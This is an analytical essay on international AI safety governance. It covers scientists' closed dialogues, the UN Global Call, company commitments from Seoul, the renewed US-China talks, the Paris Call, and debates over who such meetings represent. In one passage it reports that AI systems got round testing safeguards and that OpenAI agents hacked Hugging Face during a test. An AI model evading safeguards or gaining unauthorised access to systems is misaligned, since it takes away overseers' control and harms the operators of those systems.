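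| Reports of serious incidents | Shared reporting | Better alignment of existing reporting, and rapid alerts |
| Shutdown if a system crosses a red line | Not mentioned | Developers to be able to shut models down, with no trigger specified |
| An international body to coordinate standards | States to explore creating one | States to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |

The leaders came closest to the scientists' position on the international body. The leaders wanted it to be able to convene states when a model crossed a threshold, and the Venice scientists had proposed early-warning thresholds two years earlier. But the leaders set no threshold and promised only to explore creating the body.

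The leaders also wrote that they were acting because AI systems had recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and because leading scientists and executives were warning about the pace of development. In July, OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Aguirre (2026) writes in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* that this happened during a test run by OpenAI. The scientists' warnings may have had some influence by helping leaders interpret the incident, but the incident itself better explains the timing. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis, and this argument carries more weight because it was made before the hack.

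A binding agreement faced large obstacles. That same week at the UN, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that China was building a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries had signed up to establish. It also reports that in consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN had scheduled the dialogue's second session for May 2027, months after the Global Call's deadline.

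### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds above which they would consider a risk intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind in September 2023, before the first IDAIS dialogue, so the idea did not originate with the scientists who met in Beijing two months before the summit.

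Of the company commitments, the Seoul promises have the best-documented effect on later agreements, because the Paris signatories named them. The Global Call's organisers also cite them as evidence that companies accept the need for red lines. This overstates what the companies agreed to, because each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them, while a red line would also bind its competitors.

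In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which would have applied regardless of what its rivals did. A company that pauses alone gives up the most when its rivals are close behind, and this was the hardest of the tests of durability. Amodei still called for a slowdown seven months later, but in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a "grave danger". The company apparently found it easier to accept a limit that also bound its competitors.

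Competitors found such limits hard to arrange. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. The US government did not impose a common rule. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June that set up a voluntary framework, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked the Council for licensing in September.

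### Who restarted the US–China talks?

The official US–China dialogue on AI safety is the government action most likely to have been influenced by the AI statements. American and Chinese experts had met unofficially for years, and on 20 September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two governments had established their own dialogue. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) describes the talks as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office.

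Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start the dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. Whether the unofficial meetings influenced that decision is less clear. *From Geneva* (Brookings, 2026), written by the organisers of a long-running Track II dialogue between Brookings, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University, explains that such talks let experts explore issues before governments have settled their positions. Xiao Qian, a deputy director at Tsinghua's security centre, also argued publicly for cooperation in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She found it remarkable that the two governments had gone more than two years without official talks on AI despite a growing number of incidents.

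One detail is consistent with the scientists having influenced the planned talks. The London dialogue of April 2026 concentrated on non-state actors, and in May Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models from non-state actors (Quartz, 2026). But the scientists and Bessent may have been reacting to the same models. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* raises the possibility that Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the talks.

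The unofficial talks may also have affected how the governments prepared for official ones. At the previous official meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, the delegations were mismatched, according to Brookings. The United States sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Before the 2026 talks, a source told Quartz that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. Chinese officials could have drawn that lesson from participants in the unofficial talks or from what went wrong in Geneva.

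Both governments had other reasons to talk. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials valued the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The talks were also part of wider bargaining over trade, and the delegations discussed tariffs and a new Board of Trade at the same meeting. It is therefore plausible that the scientists' dialogues influenced the decision to talk, and somewhat more plausible that Track II talks devoted to national security did, but neither influence is documented.

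It is also too early to call the dialogue between the United States and China a change in conduct. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, but Chinese state media mentioned only issues "relating to AI", without details (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). A second round of talks was due in November, but as of 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff the notification channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

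The proposal resembles one from Venice, where the scientists wanted national safety authorities to agree on incident reporting, a register of models, "tripwires" and contingency plans. The notification system would cover only incident reporting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. As another reason to worry about channels, Lim and Kok cite the accidental American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, after which US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told them that the notification system would be easy to achieve but would do little to reduce competition.

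The two governments had agreed on less demanding texts before. Domino Theory reports that both signed a set of principles on emerging technologies at a G20 meeting shortly before the talks. That makes the dialogue look more like one of several small steps officials were already taking than a breakthrough by outside experts.

### State laws and the Paris Call

California and New York went further than the federal government. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require something the Seoul companies had promised to do voluntarily, so a link to Seoul is plausible.

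A link to the scientists' dialogues is harder to support. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's law, had introduced an earlier AI safety bill in February 2024, a month before the Beijing meeting. California's governor vetoed that bill and then commissioned advice from a group of experts in the state, who could influence the law much more directly than anyone in Beijing or Venice. Wiener also signed the Global Call, but it appeared after the legislature had passed his second bill. Commercial interest also helped. Anthropic endorsed the second bill, and a company that already publishes a framework loses little when the law makes its competitors publish one.

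The Paris Call has more direct connections to the closed meetings. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies as the first signatories, along with four civil society groups, including AI Safety Connect and Bengio's organisation LawZero. People who had drafted earlier statements therefore endorsed this one. They may plausibly have influenced its wording, but this is undocumented.

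The version the Dutch government published the next day added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the list but omitted the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also added "verification" to the areas in which the signatories said they urgently wanted results. Like the two versions of the Venice statement, the Paris texts do not show who wanted the change.

The most concrete new promise is that developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, even during training and internal use. Anthropic signed it nine months after dropping its commitments to pause. The decisions are compatible because the Paris signatories promised to be able to stop a model but did not say when they would have to. The promise to support outside evaluation is even weaker, since it applies where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could comply without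 changing anything.

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. She also notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussion. France had its own reasons for holding the meeting. Tanner and colleagues trace its practice of seating company heads beside national leaders to a summit in February 2025. The signatories wrote that rigorous evaluation would build trust and enable wider adoption of AI, which would benefit every company that signed. The US midterm elections six days earlier may have made American companies keener to appear cooperative, but the meeting was probably planned before then.

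### A study that could measure the effect

No study of AI meetings matches RAND's reviews of medical records. The evidence on AI consists mostly of texts, participants' claims and the order of events. A comparable study is possible, with model releases taking the place of patients:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, researchers would break the statements into recommendations that a company either follows or does not. One might be to give outside evaluators access at least 30 days before release.
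2. They would check every major release by a fixed list of developers, starting two or three years before the first meeting. The people doing the checking would not know which recommendations came from a meeting.
3. They would do the same for similar recommendations that no meeting had endorsed, as a control.
4. They would analyse the results as an interrupted time series, with major incidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, as separate interruptions.

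Researchers would need more than public documents to tell whether the AI statements changed what companies and governments do. Companies write their own safety reports, and self-reports can be inaccurate. Ontario's obstetricians, for example, reported fewer caesareans than their hospitals recorded. Researchers would therefore need auditors who could inspect companies' test results and access logs. For governments, they would need successive drafts of laws and declarations, and interviews with the officials who wrote them.

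Even a careful study of this kind would be observational. Organisers could get stronger evidence from an experiment like the Canadian trial of local opinion leaders. After a meeting, they would randomly choose half of the agreed recommendations and send respected engineers to help companies carry them out. The other half would receive only the usual publicity. This would test the follow-up rather than the meeting, but in medicine follow-up was what worked.

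The main difficulty is the small number of companies. Suppose that companies adopt 30 per cent of recommendations without follow-up and 50 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the researchers need about 93 independent decisions in each group. Ten companies considering the same recommendation do not provide ten independent decisions, because they watch one another and face the same laws. If their decisions have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for the effective number of experts gives

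10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) ≈ 2.7

Each group would then need about 35 recommendations, or 70 in all. The Beijing scientists agreed on five red lines, so researchers would have to combine results from many meetings. Organisers would also have to write recommendations specific enough to check.

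## Do AI safety meetings speak for more than the people invited?

Even if companies and governments followed an AI statement closely, people who were not at the meeting could still deny that the participants had any right to speak for them. Critics of private AI meetings object mainly to the guest list. They argue that the meetings include companies but not people whom AI has already harmed, and that secrecy hides what the companies ask for. Senators and campaign groups made all these complaints about a series of forums the US Senate held in 2023.

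### The Senate's closed forums

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, convened nine AI Insight Forums that autumn with one other Democrat and two Republicans. He planned for experts to sit together "trying to come to some consensus and some solutions" while senators and their staff listened, according to VentureBeat. He thought ordinary hearings, which revolve around senators' questions, would not suit such a complex subject.

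More than 60 senators attended the first forum, on 13 September. *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the guests. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 22 experts met in two sessions, both closed to the press and public. Afterwards, Schumer announced what they had agreed, including that the government should play a role in regulating AI and support innovation. Later forums covered topics including work, elections, privacy, copyright, "doomsday scenarios" and national security.

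Two senators who rarely agree were the loudest opponents. Josh Hawley, a Republican, stayed away and told Communications Daily (2023) that legislation should not be "dictated by tech moguls". Fortune (2023) reports that he also had reservations about giving the companies that created AI a large part in regulating it. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attended but asked why the organisers had barred the press. She also objected to having to sit in silence, telling Raw Story, "I'm a U.S. senator and I don't get to ask questions."

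The usual argument that closed meetings let people speak frankly is not very convincing here, because each executive spoke in front of competitors and more than 60 politicians, any of whom could talk to reporters on the way out. Senator Cory Booker did so during the lunch break. Schumer's format may have had the advantage of letting guests challenge one another instead of answering a senator's prepared question, but they could have done that in front of reporters too.

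On 15 May 2024 Schumer's Senate AI Working Group published its *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*. The roadmap says that more than 150 experts took part in the forums, and its appendix lists them and links to their written statements. Mintz's *Senate Leadership Releases Sweeping AI Policy Agenda* (2024) describes the roadmap's eight sections and its call for $32 billion for research and development, and considers a comprehensive AI law unlikely in that Congress.

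IBM's chief executive praised the roadmap, but most of the reactions collected in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) were critical. On 20 May the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates released a "shadow report". In the text published by Friends of the Earth, they call the forums "opaque". They accept that academics and trade unions took part but argue that the process marginalised those participants' interests, and they treat the industry's praise as a sign that the industry had benefited. Another advocacy group, Public Knowledge, supported many of the shadow report's goals but called the roadmap an important step forward.

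Companies might welcome public money for research no matter who suggested it, so their praise does not prove that they captured the process. Outsiders can compare the written statements with the roadmap to see who asked for what, but they cannot check the more serious charge that the senators gave the unions' arguments less attention in the room.

### Present harms, poorer countries and a small circle

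The shadow report's signatories also said that any future effort should begin by consulting civil society and give "meaningful power" to representatives of communities that AI affects (Axios, 2024).

AI researchers had faced a similar objection a year earlier, over two public letters. One called for a pause in AI research. The other, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that virtually all the critics thought the letters neglected problems that AI was already causing. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher, called the extinction statement "openly regulatory interference". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, and others pointed out that some leading signatories ran AI companies and could have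 paused their own work.

The executives can reasonably answer Whittaker that a company that pauses alone mostly helps its rivals. Their interest in a rule does not make it a bad one, although outsiders have good reason to check whether it would burden smaller competitors more. On present harms, the best reply is that a meeting about catastrophes need not cover everything else. That reply works better for a meeting that only studies a danger than for a statement about global priorities, because people with other problems are competing for the same attention.

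Poorer countries may also have different priorities. In his foreword to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, linked safety in the Global South to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. The report estimates that fewer than 10 per cent of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so it is understandable that a minister would worry about access as well as control.

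Organisers can argue that an agreement between American and Chinese scientists matters most because only a few countries can build the most powerful systems. That is a good reason to include those who would have to keep the agreement, but it does not justify leaving out the people who would suffer if someone broke it.

Critics also complain that the same few people dominate the discussion. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) write in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists are heard far more than the researchers who do most of the work. The private meetings give this complaint some support. Three of the four IDAIS conveners, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, were also on the committee that drafted the first Singapore Consensus, and the fourth, Yao, joined it for the 2026 edition. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report,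 and the other three are among its senior advisers. Agreement between these documents therefore partly reflects the opinion of one group.

The overlap exists partly because few scientists have enough standing in both China and the West to bring the two sides together, and trust between them takes years to build. The Safe AI Forum refuses company money, which answers part of the concern about funding, but it could still depend on a few private donors who support many organisations that already share their outlook.

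### Do other AI researchers agree?

If the people at these meetings are typical of their field, surveys of AI researchers should find similar views. Two large surveys measured those views in different ways. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked researchers to estimate probabilities, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. (Katja Grace, who leads this survey for the research group AI Impacts, also wrote the study of the 1975 Asilomar conference.) O'Donovan's team at University College London asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI.

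| | AI Impacts | University College London |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate given by the researchers | 15% | 7.6% |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| Result on extreme risk | Median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry |
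| Most common worry | Not comparable | Malicious use, 10.6% |

The response rates are not directly comparable. The London figure of 7.6 per cent includes everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed answers from only 4.3 per cent of the people it invited. With so few replies, the results depend heavily on who chose to answer.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a fairly strong case that worried researchers did not skew its survey's results. The invitation did not mention risk, about 95 per cent of those who began answering finished, and respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median of 5 per cent. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them adopted an "AI-doomer,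 existential-risk" perspective.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5 per cent chance of extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The same researcher could also sign the extinction statement, since a 5 per cent chance of extinction would be an enormous risk.

Opinions also vary widely. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered one version of the extinction question gave a median of 5 per cent but a mean of 16.2 per cent, so a minority must have given much higher figures. In the London survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, and 9 per cent thought the risks were greater. The surveys support the signatories' view that the danger deserves attention, but most researchers would probably not rank it first.

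Both surveys are old for such a fast-moving field. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a new survey, in which more than half of the researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This suggests that support for restraint extends well beyond the people who attend private meetings. The American public may hold similar views, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

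People who want a slowdown may not support the limits that IDAIS proposed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts, who tended to agree that automating AI research was a serious risk, partly because it could make other risks worse. But they were sceptical of red lines and preferred measures to make companies' work more transparent.

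The interviews also suggest how much the choice of guests matters. Researchers at the leading companies regularly discussed AI that improves itself, with encouragement from their managers, while academics were systematically sceptical. An organiser who invited only one of these groups could get a sincere consensus that the other would reject.

Defenders of small meetings can fairly reply that a survey shows how common a view is among experts, not whether it is right. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety, so an organiser might prefer guests who have studied the danger. But people usually choose to study a danger because they already think it is serious. At the Harvard event, which was open to the public, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was between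 40 and 60 per cent before anyone had spoken. The question was worded slightly differently from the AI Impacts one, and AI had advanced since that survey, but much of the gap probably came from who chose to attend.

### A review with published rules

Experts can work partly in private and still tell outsiders a great deal about how they reached their conclusions. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition:

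- Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts.
- The chair appoints the writers and has the final decision on scope and wording.
- The organisers publish contributors' names, and the report should be open about their interests.
- Panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft can have their views printed.
- The report makes no policy recommendations.

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed. The United States was not among the 29, although many leading AI companies are American. About 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed a draft. No writer listed an AI developer as an employer, so the companies did not draft the text.

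The advisers were more international than the writers. Three African countries nominated advisers, but almost all the writers belonged to institutions in Europe or North America. The clearest exception was Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI in Beijing. But the team did include people who disagreed about the danger. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, both argue that AI is a "normal" technology. Dietterich, who had refused to answer the AI Impacts survey, was also a senior adviser.

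Panel members have used their right to dissent. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) prints objections from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish government's nominee, under his name. He found the tone too negative and asked for more on human rights and on AI's effects on education and democracy. The rules did not oblige the chair to broaden the report in response. The 2026 edition is narrower than the one before it, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

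Because of the chair's authority, one country cannot block an unwelcome finding, and the writers need not reduce the text to what everyone will accept. But the report is not a consensus statement. Bengio and colleagues state that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it, so it is wrong to cite it as the agreed opinion of 29 countries.

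### The UN panel

The UN chose its experts more publicly. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates and serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. The Secretary-General proposed the names, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. New Kerala's *UN Launches Global AI Panel with 40 Experts* reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list published by IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, includes nominees from Nigeria, Pakistan, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Senegal and Uganda, and two from the United States.

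The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a mandate to record both agreement and disagreement among scientists without prescribing policy. Tanner and colleagues note that the findings informed the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to which the UN invited all 193 member states. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026).

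The Assembly's vote gives the panel a stronger claim to speak to governments than any private meeting has. That claim is weaker with people who think their government ignores them, and the vote may also bring political pressure. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed winning political support through an advisory council that could change the wording of reports by a two-thirds vote. Governments might accept such a report more readily, but readers would have to ask which sentences the scientists had written.

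### What disclosure would fix

Organisers of private meetings could easily adopt some of these practices, such as naming everyone who attended, saying who paid, and recording how many participants disagreed and why. Each measure would answer only some of the objections.

| Objection | Participant list | Funding disclosure | Recorded dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or one network dominate the invitations | Outsiders can check | Shows shared donors | Little use if no opponents were invited |
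| People already harmed by AI are missing | Shows the gap but does not fill it | No help | No help |
| Poorer countries are thinly represented | Shows the gap but does not fill it | Shows whether organisers paid for travel | No help |
| Companies shape rules for themselves | Shows which companies attended | Shows financial ties | Shows what they resisted, if names are given |
| The statement exaggerates agreement | Shows who did not sign | No help | Meets most of the objection |

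Schumer's group published the names of all the participants in the Senate forums, but critics still rejected the process because they thought participants had unequal influence. To answer them, organisers would have to share control over the agenda or the draft, which publishing names does not do.

Disclosure can also put participants at risk. Some scientists at international meetings come from states that punish open dissent, and they may be able to criticise official policy only if nobody repeats what they said. IDAIS already names its signatories, so signing is evidently safe enough for them. A full list of participants would be more dangerous, because anyone could compare it with the signatures and see who had refused. In those cases organisers could publish how many people declined to sign and a summary of their reasons, and let an independent auditor see the names. Companies have a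 weaker claim to this protection, because a firm that opposes a limit on its own products risks embarrassment rather than prison.
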